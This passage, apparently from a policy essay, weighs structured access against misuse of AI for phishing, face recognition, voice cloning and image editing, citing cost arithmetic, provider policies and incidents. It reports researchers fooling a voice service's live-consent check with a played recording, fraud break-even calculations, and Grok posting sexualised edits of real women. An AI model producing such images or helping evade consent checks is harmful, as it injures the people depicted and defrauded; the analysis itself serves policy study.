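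In Hashcash, the best-known version of this scheme, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string. The computer keeps changing the number until the string begins with a required quantity of zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one. The solution contains the recipient's address, so the sender cannot reuse it for anyone else.

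Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run and that spammers could plausibly charge advertisers a tenth of a cent per email. To make a dollar a day in profit from each machine, a spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to keep the machine below that number. The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, which left a margin of a factor of 33, but spammers would buy faster machines, and this reduced the margin to a factor of about 8.

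Spammers did not have to buy machines, since they could take over other people's with viruses. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines. To reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would take 346 seconds of computing. An honest user who sent 60 emails a day would then need nearly six hours of computing. Many people send far more than the average, and data from a large British internet provider showed that a puzzle this hard would stop a significant number of them from sending their usual mail.

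Charging money would have avoided the problem of stolen computing time, but Laurie and Clayton calculated in slides about the same work that one cent per email would cost the world $91 billion a year.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that senders need not all do the same amount of computation. They proposed a puzzle that takes about 350 seconds for new senders and one that takes 10 seconds for senders with 14 legitimate emails on record. A sender would go back to the longer puzzle as soon as a filter caught them sending spam. In a simulation where the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest users 52.

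Their scheme works even with a poor filter, because a spammer has to get past it many times. Suppose it catches only 30% of spam. The chance that it misses 14 spam emails in a row is 0.7 to the power of 14, or less than 1%, so the spammer almost always faces the hard puzzle. But each mistake also affects an honest user's next 14 messages, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of that user's emails requires the hard puzzle for about 13% of them. These mistakes account for most of the 52 seconds.

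An AI provider can copy this arrangement more easily than email providers could, because it already has an account for every customer. It can start new customers on low limits, raise them over time, and close an account when it finds fraud. But this approach also has the weakness that Laurie and Clayton found. Fraudsters can use stolen payment cards or hijacked accounts to make someone else pay, much as spammers used other people's infected computers.

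### What a fraudster can afford

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider charges $10 per million output tokens and a phishing email takes 500 tokens, so the text costs half a cent. If a mass scam earns $500 from one message in 50,000, it brings in an average of one cent per message. The fraudster keeps half a cent of that, before the other costs of the scam.

To make this scam unprofitable, the provider would have to charge more than $20 per million tokens, which would double every honest customer's bill. A company that spends $2,000 a month on customer support would pay $4,000. The scammer could avoid the increase by using a competitor.

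Closing accounts is more promising. If the fraudster sends 1,000 messages a day from one account, it clears $5 a day. If the provider closes it after a day, the scam stops paying once a new account costs more than $5 to obtain. More generally:

break-even cost of an account = days before the ban × messages per day × (takings per message − cost of the text)

An honest customer pays $5 to open an account only once, which is less than one and a half cents a day over a year, while the scammer has to pay it every morning. The provider could take the money as a deposit, or require a phone number or an identity check instead. But if the provider takes 30 days to notice the fraud, an account has to cost more than $150 to stop it, and many honest customers would not pay that.

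Another fraudster might research each victim, perhaps an employee who approves invoices, and earn $3,000 from one message in 1,000, which averages $3 per message.

| | Mass scam | Targeted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per message | 1 cent | $3 |
| Cost of the text | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Cleared per account per day, 1,000 messages | $5 | $2,995 |
| Cleared per account per day, 20 messages | 10 cents | $59.90 |
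| Token price at which the fraud stops paying | $20 per million | $6,000 per million |

No provider could charge $6,000 per million tokens and keep its honest customers. A limit of 20 messages a day would hurt mass scammers, but a fraudster who sends targeted messages could still spend nearly $60 on a new account every day. The limit would also make the service useless to a business that answers hundreds of customers. Pricing is therefore least effective against the spear phishing that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, at least when it is well targeted.

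Per-use pricing works better against spam that earns very little per message. Laurie and Clayton put the response rate to spam at around 0.003% in 2004, or one sale for every 33,000 emails. At that rate, an advertiser who paid half a cent for each text would have to make $167 on every sale to break even, which rules out most ordinary products. Even with a model that cost a tenth as much, the advertiser would need to make almost $17.

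But such a spammer doesn't need a new text for each recipient. He can pay half a cent for one convincing email and send it to 50,000 people, using a simple program to insert their names. A hashcash puzzle would have prevented this because each solution was valid for only one recipient. An AI provider charges for writing the email but can't see the copies or charge for them. Spam filters may catch identical messages more easily, but the spammer could still buy a hundred versions for 50 cents.

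### Whether text generation still needs restricting

OpenAI's report on GPT-2 concerns a model far weaker than current ones, and OpenAI's 2024 example concerns state-linked hackers rather than ordinary fraudsters. Neither shows how much phishing AI wrote in 2025 and 2026, or how many accounts providers closed for it. Without such figures, a judgement has to rest mainly on what fraudsters could use instead and how much restrictions would burden everyone else.

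The case for keeping an ordinary text generator's weights private to prevent phishing is now weak. A fraudster refused by one provider can download a model that writes fluent emails, and some capable ones run on a personal computer. Publishing another model of similar ability therefore adds little risk. This was already true of the full GPT-2 by November 2019. Hosting GPT-3 had a greater benefit at first, because it was much more capable than earlier models and no equal was available to download, but that benefit was temporary.

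The type of harm also weighs against restricting text generation. Phishing can ruin victims, and some never recover their money, but banks can reverse some payments and companies can require a second person to approve large transfers. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email. Restrictions on text generation affect people who draft letters, translate documents or answer customers, and nearly all of them are honest. Providers also cannot reliably identify fraudulent requests one at a time, because an email asking an accountant to pay an overdue invoice looks the same whether the invoice is real or not.

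A provider that hosts a text generator for commercial reasons should still ban fraudsters. The controls cost little once the model is on the provider's machines, and they can stop criminals who lack the skill or patience to run their own model. They work best on accounts that send many similar requests. Low usage limits for new accounts are better than a higher price for everyone. But these are reasons to run a hosted service responsibly, not reasons to offer the text generator only in hosted form.

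This conclusion applies to writing text and could be wrong for a system that also finds victims, studies their colleagues and keeps up a conversation for weeks. Such a system might increase the money made per message far more than better prose would. If a hosted system were much better at this than any downloadable one, withholding its weights could prevent a lot of fraud for as long as the gap lasted, although the price per token would prevent almost none. A developer could measure the gap before release by running simulated phishing campaigns against employees of companies that agreed to take part, using its own system for half and the best downloadable one for the rest.

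## Face recognition services

A face recognition service consists of a model that turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and a database of known faces to compare it with. A company can keep the database on its own machines even if anyone can download an equally good model, so restrictions may still work for face recognition after they have stopped working for text generators, which have no comparable database.

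### From a photograph to a name

Microsoft sells a hosted service called Face API and calls the string of numbers a facial template. The customer first enrols people by submitting their photographs, and the model makes a template from each one. To search, the customer submits a new photograph, called the probe image. The software makes a template from it, compares that template with every enrolled one and gives each comparison a confidence score between 0 and 1. Faces that score above a chosen threshold form the candidate list. Microsoft stores the templates under random identifiers, and the customer keeps the list that links identifiers to names.

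Many systems treat a template as a direction in space, because training pushes photographs of the same person towards the same direction. If all templates have length 1, the similarity of templates a and b is:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Real templates often contain 512 numbers, but this example uses three. If the probe's template is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Ana's is (0.8, 0.6, 0), their similarity is 0.96. Ben's template, (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48. At a threshold of 0.7, only Ana appears on the candidate list. She may still be the wrong person, because a lookalike can pass the threshold if the person in the photograph never enrolled. Microsoft warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match.

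Larger databases contain more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10,000 employees produces a false candidate about once in 100 searches. Each search of 3 billion web photographs produces about 3,000 false candidates. The provider can reduce false matches by raising the similarity threshold, but the software will then miss more true matches.

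In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's Rekognition service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs (Fortune, 2020). The ACLU had compared all 535 members with 25,000 photographs, or about 13 million pairs. The service wrongly matched only about two pairs per million, yet it matched about 5% of the members to a stranger's arrest photograph. Amazon argued that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for police work.

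Banks often use a simpler check called verification, which compares two photographs, such as a selfie and the photo on an identity card. It cannot identify a stranger, because it doesn't search a database.

### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon allow

In 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". It made an exception the following year for film and television companies. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) describes a hosted feature that recognised thousands of actors and athletes. Google assembled the database from licensed images, and customers could not add anyone to it, even for private use. Google also checked each customer by hand, restricted the feature to professionally produced video and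 let celebrities opt out. Shevlane cites the feature as an early example of structured access.

A customer who lied to get through this review could find out which films an actor had appeared in, but the fixed database prevented them from identifying a neighbour, without Google having to judge individual requests. The fixed database also made the feature useless for almost everything else. Google Cloud scheduled the feature's shutdown for 16 September 2025, and its Vision API otherwise detects faces without identifying them. Google has since dropped a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms, so it could reverse its position on face recognition more easily than before. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises Google for dropping the pledge.

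Microsoft lets customers build their own databases, so it has to control who its customers are and what they do. In June 2020 it announced that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until strong regulation was in force. Two years later it introduced Limited Access, which requires customers to apply before they can use identification or verification, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and each must choose an approved use when it registers. Anyone may still use face detection, which finds faces without identifying them.

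Approved commercial uses include opening a bank account, entering a building, finding duplicate or blocked users and searching film archives. Public bodies may also search for missing people, identify the dead or respond to an imminent danger to life. Courts and prosecutors may identify an adult suspect who is already in custody, if the country has an independent judiciary. Microsoft bars state and local police in the US from the service. It also forbids police anywhere to run live face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras, and refused a California police department's request to do so, according to Biometric Update.

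These rules depend heavily on customers being honest. A company that admits staff at its front door and one that watches for union organisers can send Microsoft the same kind of photographs. Microsoft deletes each photograph once it has made a template, and nobody can reconstruct the photograph from the template. This protects the people in the database but leaves Microsoft with less evidence if it later suspects misuse. Working only with customers it knows partly makes up for this, but disadvantages small companies and charities that have no account team.

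Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition in June 2020 and extended it indefinitely in May 2021, according to ACLU (2021). The moratorium was still in the May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It bars police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations but lets them use it to look for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found the words "criminal investigations" in copies of the terms dating back to 26 June 2020, about two weeks after Amazon's announcement.

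The article also reports that the FBI uses Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images. The FBI declined to say whether it can use the face recognition features, and Amazon denied breaching its moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee claims in a UK lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police, which the company also denies. Because Amazon hosts the service, it can check which customers compare faces and cut off their access, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

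Police who cannot use these services can still buy from specialist suppliers such as NEC, so the moratoria may have changed who sells face recognition to police more than how much police use it. But the moratoria show that a large provider can refuse a whole class of customers and stay in business.

### Companies that search the web for faces

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, collects photographs from websites and sells searches of them, mainly to police. Plaintiffs who sued the company in 2020 said it had already gathered more than three billion photographs. An officer logs in, uploads a photograph and receives similar ones with links to the pages they came from. Clearview therefore already offers vetted access, since it can check its customers, record their searches and close their accounts.

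These controls do nothing for the people in Clearview's database, most of whom never agreed to be there. Regulators object to the collection itself, which happens before any customer searches. The controls also don't protect people who fear what an approved customer will do, because vetting only confirms who the customer is. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, buys from Clearview, and a leaked document describes face recognition apps available to officials across the agency, according to Cushing and Masnick in *Clearview stories*.

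PimEyes, a search engine founded in Poland, sells similar searches to the general public. It returns photographs and web addresses but no names, though the linked page often includes the person's name. The company tells customers to search only for their own face, but journalists have used it to find other people. It could enforce the rule by requiring a live selfie that matches the uploaded photograph. A data protection regulator in Germany opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022, after the company's owners had moved its registration outside the EU.

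| Service | Who assembles the database | Who may search it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's celebrity feature | Google, from licensed images | Approved media companies, until September 2025 |
| Microsoft Face API | The customer | Approved customers, for listed uses |
| Amazon Rekognition | The customer | Most customers, but not police in criminal investigations |
| Clearview AI | Clearview, from the web | Mainly police and government agencies |
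| PimEyes | PimEyes, from the web | Anyone who pays |

European regulators have found it much easier to fine Clearview than to make it comply. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

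The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled the next year that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview appealed to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argues, among other things, that UK data protection law does not cover work it does for foreign governments. Privacy International, a charity that has intervened in the case, replies that only the governments themselves can claim that exemption. If Clearview wins on this point, selling only to foreign governments would free a company from the law, so the restriction would not show that the company was being careful.

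In the US, Clearview settled with the ACLU in 2022 and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies. In a separate class action, it offered the plaintiffs a stake worth 23% of the company, because a large cash payment could have bankrupted it. Legal Newsline's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* reports that an appeals court rejected that deal in July 2026 because the lawyers had not fairly represented all the plaintiffs. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that objectors had also complained that the deal would not stop Clearview from collecting faces. The 2022 settlement has probably protected the public more than any of the fines, because it keeps the database away from most private buyers.

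### Restricting the model or the database

Anyone can now download a good face-matching model. A model trained with ArcFace, a method that researchers published in 2018, scored 99.83% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test, making about ten mistakes on 6,000 pairs of photographs. The InsightFace project distributes models trained this way under a licence that allows only non-commercial research, but a stalker can ignore that restriction.

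The test is easy, however, and one error in every 600 pairs would make a search of a large database useless. InsightFace also reports results on a harder set that includes blurred and turned faces. On that set, one of its free models matches about 97% of pairs of photographs of the same person, at a threshold where it wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 10,000. At that rate, a search of 10,000 people would produce about one false candidate, which a person could rule out by eye, but a search of 3 billion photographs would produce 300,000.

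The best commercial systems may handle large databases better than free models. In 2018 NIST, the US standards institute, found that the best commercial system failed in 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photographs. Those were mostly police portraits, which are much easier to match than snapshots, so the result does not show how much worse free models are. Free models are good enough for a few thousand faces, but it is less clear that they could search the whole web.

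Withholding one more matching model therefore prevents very little small-scale misuse. Restricting a web-sized database looks more promising, since someone who has only a model cannot name a stranger. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that the UK's deletion order could end its business. The company has an obvious reason to exaggerate in court, but the database is plausibly most of what its customers pay for.

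A rival company could build its own database of face templates. A template of 512 numbers takes about two kilobytes, so templates for three billion photographs need about six terabytes and would fit on one large hard drive. Storage is therefore cheap, and a thief could carry the whole database away. Collecting the photographs takes more work because many websites block automated copying, but Clearview gathered its first three billion within about three years of its founding.

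Anadolu Agency's *Major fines, lawsuits against Big Tech over AI and data practices* reports that Meta deleted more than a billion face templates after closing a feature that suggested whom to tag in photographs. Such deletion may not be permanent, because a company that keeps the photographs can make new templates from them. An effective deletion order would also have to cover the photographs and forbid the company to collect them again.

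Many harmful users of face recognition don't need photographs from the web. An employer has photographs of its staff, and a government has passport photographs. Either can search its own collection with a downloaded model, even if Clearview is restricted. Restricting databases can make it harder for strangers to identify people in the street, but only laws on the use of face recognition can restrain an institution that already holds the photographs.

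A provider with a web-sized face database should, at a minimum, limit customers to per-use access, because anyone with a copy could search it without limit or record. Metering adds little protection, since a stalker needs only one successful search. Providers would prevent more misuse by vetting customers, requiring a case number for each search and letting an outside auditor read the logs.

### Legitimate uses and the law

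Most of the ordinary benefits of face recognition do not require a database gathered from the web. To catch people who open bank accounts with stolen documents, verification compares only two photographs. When Amazon announced its moratorium, it exempted organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. These organisations can often search collections of relevant photographs rather than everyone's.

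Web-sized databases are most useful when investigators need to identify someone who is not in police files. Police have used Clearview to identify children in images of sexual abuse, and few people would want them to lose that ability. A service limited to specialist units could preserve it with far fewer searches than Clearview now sells, but it would still need a database of people who never agreed to be in it.

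Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies regardless of who the customers are, but it leaves the matching model legal. The Act covers companies that sell in the EU or whose results are used there, so a US company that searches Europeans' faces for US police may fall outside it. European regulators would then have to rely on data protection fines, which they have struggled to enforce.

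The Act also limits live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only to find missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate people suspected of certain serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand. The Act allows searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk, which brings further duties that the EU has postponed. It does not class verification as high-risk.

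The UK government plans to introduce a law specifically on police use of face recognition and create an independent body to monitor compliance, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. That body could inspect a police force that runs a downloaded model on its own photographs, which no provider of a hosted service can do.

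## Voice cloning and altered images of real people

Voice cloning and image editing tools produce a recording or picture of something a real person never said or did. The user has already chosen that person, whereas a face recognition service identifies a stranger from a photograph. The user normally has to supply a recording or photograph of the person, so a provider that hosts the tool can ask whether that person agreed.

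Brundage and colleagues used voice synthesis as their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. In 2018 the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to sell imitations of a chosen speaker's voice. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to want these for automated spear phishing and disinformation. They also saw a case for openness, because security researchers could use the same technology in authorised tests of a company's defences.

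### From a short recording to a reusable voice

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a model that can clone a voice from only 15 seconds of speech. The model trains on recordings paired with transcripts, learning to predict the sounds a speaker will make for a given text, across many voices, accents and speaking styles. It doesn't have to be retrained for each new speaker. The user supplies a sample of the voice, its transcript and some new text. The model then starts with random noise and removes it step by step until what remains closely matches how that speaker would say the new text.

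A hosted service can save a cloned voice and give it an identifier, which the customer's software includes in later requests. The provider can therefore intervene when a customer creates a voice and each time someone uses it.

When a customer clones a voice, the provider can require a recording in which the speaker gives consent. Software checks the words and compares the voice with the sample being cloned. If every speaker reads the same sentence, an attacker may be able to reuse an old recording. Microsoft asks speakers to state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company should be no use to another. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, recommends a unique script, which would make old recordings useless.

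The provider can also refuse voices that sound too much like those of politicians and celebrities. It has to compare each new voice with every voice on a protected list, and some ordinary people sound like famous ones. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. With 1,000 voices on the list, the provider would turn away about 1% of honest customers. The list also doesn't protect a student whose voice a fraudster has copied from a social media video.

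When someone generates speech with a cloned voice, the provider can add a watermark that listeners don't notice but software can detect. Investigators can later use the watermark to identify the service that produced a clip, and the service's records may then show which account made it. But watermarks and records don't warn the person who answers a scam call. Consumer Reports also wants providers to block phrases that are common in scams. This is harder to do well, because the same phrases can appear in legitimate recordings, such as an audiobook of a novel in which a frightened grandson asks for money.

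### OpenAI's slow release of voice cloning

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and first used it with voices it chose itself. The model powered ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and six preset voices for developers from November 2023. OpenAI recorded professional actors for both.

OpenAI gave voice cloning only to a small group of partners, according to its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. The company also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a precaution that works no matter who has the model.

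A complete refusal to offer cloning would have prevented useful projects by the partners. HeyGen, a video company, translated speakers' words into other languages while keeping their own voices. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project.

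OpenAI never released Voice Engine widely. When it launched a later set of audio models, developers could still use only preset voices. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o, a more general model, appeared to have replaced Voice Engine. Cloning later returned as Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025 but said that OpenAI still limited the feature to eligible customers for safety reasons.

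That limit remained in October 2026. Customers had to apply through OpenAI's sales team, and an approved organisation could create at most 20 voices from recordings. OpenAI rejects a consent recording that doesn't match its set sentence, or a voice sample from someone other than the person who consented. However, the English sentence names only OpenAI as the user of the voice, so an actor's consent recording for one customer might also work for another.

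Any API customer can instead describe a voice in words, such as that of a calm adult with an American accent, and OpenAI will generate it. OpenAI forbids customers from asking it to imitate a named person. This is sensible, because a company that wants a pleasant voice for its support line doesn't need to copy anyone's. OpenAI can then reserve its checks for the smaller number of customers who want a particular person's voice.

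OpenAI keeps better records of who created a voice than of the speech generated with it. Customers cannot create voices under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI does not store their requests, but they can generate speech under it with GPT-Live, OpenAI's live conversation model. When they do, OpenAI could link a voice to an account but might be unable to confirm that the account had produced a particular clip.

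The spoken consent rule also excludes some of the people who need voice cloning most. Someone who has lost the ability to speak fluently may be unable to read the consent sentence aloud, and an old recording, such as a school video, will not contain it. A provider could make an exception for patients whose hospital confirms their identity and wishes.

### Six services and one borrowed voice

Many companies sold voice cloning with far fewer checks. For a study published in March 2025, Consumer Reports chose six companies whose tools were free or cheap and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. NBC News' *AI can steal your voice, and there's not much you can do* also gives the tools' prices and explains how the researchers got around one of the checks.

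| Service | Check on consent | Result | Price of a custom voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The customer ticks a box | Easily cloned | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | The customer ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Easily cloned | Free |
| Resemble AI | The speaker must record live | Cloned by playing a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | The speaker must record a set consent statement | Hard to fake without another cloning service | Free |

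Consumer Reports concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Only Descript's check was much of an obstacle. In 2019, Descript had bought Lyrebird, the business that worried Brundage and colleagues in 2018.

Price was a poor indicator of protection against misuse. ElevenLabs charged the most but checked consent no better than the free services. Its payment records could, however, help it identify a customer if someone later complained. Descript asked only for a name or an email address, so an abuser could have been harder to find, but it did more to prevent abuse. Consumer Reports recommends that services both check consent and keep a credit card on file.

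Brookman also told the subcommittee that in the vast majority of cases, fraudsters use commercial tools rather than build their own. If that is right, better checks at a few popular services would meaningfully reduce fraud. It is less clear how often family emergency scams involve cloned voices. One grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from a "grandson", and did not believe the teller who recognised the scam, because the voice had sounded right. But victims cannot tell a clone from a good mimic, and this kind of scam is older than cloning software.

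### The fake Biden call

In one case, investigators did identify the tool. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wanted a message in President Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes what he did. An acquaintance made the recording with software on ElevenLabs' website, and Kramer's father paid $150 for the recording. On 21 January, two days before the vote, a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the message. The calls displayed the phone number of a local Democratic organiser's family.

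Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the audio was made with ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs then traced the clip to an account and suspended the user, according to an unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2024). By then the primary was over. Investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls back through the telephone companies that carried them, each of which could identify the customer that had sent it the calls.

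The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller number. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). So even when a provider identifies the account and the person behind the scheme admits to it, punishment may depend on other laws.

Neither a price nor a quota would have prevented the call, because ElevenLabs' software had to produce only one short recording, which the calling company then played thousands of times. A list of protected voices could have prevented it by blocking the acquaintance's first attempt to clone the president's voice.

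### Downloadable voices

Anyone refused by a hosted service can run a cloning model at home. Resemble AI itself published one, Chatterbox, in 2025. Qwen3-TTS, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in January 2026, can imitate a speaker from about three seconds of audio. Most claims about how natural these models sound come from their developers, so it is hard to say how far they trail the best hosted services. A fraudster may not need the best, since a frightened person listening over the phone will miss many flaws. Chatterbox watermarks its output, but anyone running it can remove that step.

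These models also weaken hosted services' consent checks, because an attacker can use a cloned voice to fake the consent sentence. But that attacker already has a working clone, so they gain only whatever extra quality the hosted service offers. The check still stops people who would not bother to install a model.

Withholding the weights of one more ordinary voice model therefore prevents little fraud. The case for hosting is stronger if a model is clearly better than the free ones at something fraudsters need, such as holding a live conversation in a copied voice. Brookman described criminals who already change their face and voice in real time, so a developer would have to compare its model with the tools those criminals use now. Any company that hosts cloning should require spoken consent, with a separate route for people who cannot speak. Nearly every honest customer can get a speaker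 to read one sentence, so few safeguards would be easier for legitimate users to meet.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Consent is harder to check for photographs, because the person in the picture is usually absent when someone edits it. A provider has to decide which changes to refuse, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, refused too few at the end of 2025.

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on Musk's social network, X. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result in public. In late December many of them asked it to undress women in photographs, or to put them in bikinis. xAI ran Grok on its own machines and could have refused any of these requests.

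AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of those images, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The group also identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

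These figures measure the problem only roughly. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, estimated the ages, and a picture of someone in minimal attire is not always abusive. Some users probably altered pictures of themselves. The sample also leaves out images that people made privately. Even so, the tool produced too many revealing pictures in a week, some apparently of children, for a few rare filter failures to explain.

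X first responded with a warning from its Safety account, which said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, asked X to explain by 9 January how it was protecting people in the UK.

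On 9 January Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced technical limits to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and said it would block such images where they were illegal. X kept the payment rule, arguing that it would help hold abusers accountable.

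### What payment did and what filtering did

Requiring payment reduced the number of people who could ask the Grok account for an image and tied each of them to a payment record. But Grok would still alter a stranger's photograph for a subscriber, and non-subscribers could at first still use its separate app and website. The filter applied to the image itself, so it protected the person in the photograph regardless of who made the request.

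Suppose 10,000 people a day each ask a tool to undress someone in a photo, and 5% of them are subscribers. Restricting the tool to subscribers cuts the number of images to 500 a day. A filter that blocks 95% of the requests has the same effect, even if the tool is free. With both measures, 25 images a day get through.

The payment rule will be less effective if some people subscribe in order to continue, and a month's subscription is cheap for someone who wants to humiliate a former partner. The filter will also be less effective if users learn which wordings it misses, but the provider can fix those gaps once it notices them. It has no obvious way to price out a determined abuser without also losing honest subscribers.

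A payment record can deter people who expect someone to act on it, so X has to look for abuse, close accounts and answer police requests. An abuser may also pay with a stolen card, and learning the abuser's name does little for a victim once the picture has spread. Charging also means that X earns money from accounts it should close. Requiring payment is therefore useful alongside a filter but should not replace it.

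The AI Forensics sample ends before X introduced either measure, so it cannot show how effective each one was. A fair test would require sending the same requests from free and paying accounts, before and after each change, using photographs of volunteers.

Filtering can also block legitimate requests. A swimwear shop may want to see its products on a model who has agreed to it, and an artist may want to paint a nude from a photograph. These customers could use a service that checks the model's consent, or hire a photographer. They lose little compared with a woman who finds a fake nude of herself posted under her holiday picture.

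### What regulators have done since

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include preventing people in the UK from seeing intimate images shared without consent, taking down illegal material quickly and keeping children away from pornography. X also had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. This last duty matters most for new image tools because it applies before anyone has been hurt.

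Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that Ofcom was also looking at whether xAI had broken any rules, and that the European Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

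Formal enforcement has been much slower than the changes to the product. X announced its filter nine days after Ofcom first made contact. Ofcom was still publishing news of its investigation nine months after opening it, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). The threat of a fine may have hurried X, but so may public anger, and we can't tell from the timing alone how much each mattered.

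In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures cover images from any source. Unlike a hosted image tool, a social network can remove a picture whether it was made with Grok or with a program on someone's laptop.

### Nudify apps and downloadable image models

Sexual deepfakes were common long before Grok made them. Brookman cites a 2019 review that found 96% of online deepfakes were pornographic, and a 2023 count of at least 244,625 videos added to the main deepfake pornography sites over seven years. About 113,000 of those were added in 2023, 54% more than in the year before.

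"Nudify" apps, which promise to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude, are easy to find. Many are hosted services that sell images by the credit, so their operators could check every request and ban any customer. They don't, because these images are what they are in business to sell. Per-use access protects the public only if the provider wants to prevent the harm or is legally required to.

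Providers cannot control image models that people can download. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of faked sexual images from these models as considerable. Even if a developer leaves nude pictures out of the training data, users can train the model further to generate them.

Grok added to the harm even though other tools could already make the same pictures. It needed no installation, special website or skill, and it published the picture where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it. A person who would never install an image model might request a picture in a one-line reply as a joke. Anyone who assessed marginal risk only by whether the same picture could be made elsewhere would have missed this added harm.

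### Laws on intimate images

Laws against non-consensual intimate images differ in whom they hold responsible. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if the person who typed the request never shares the result.

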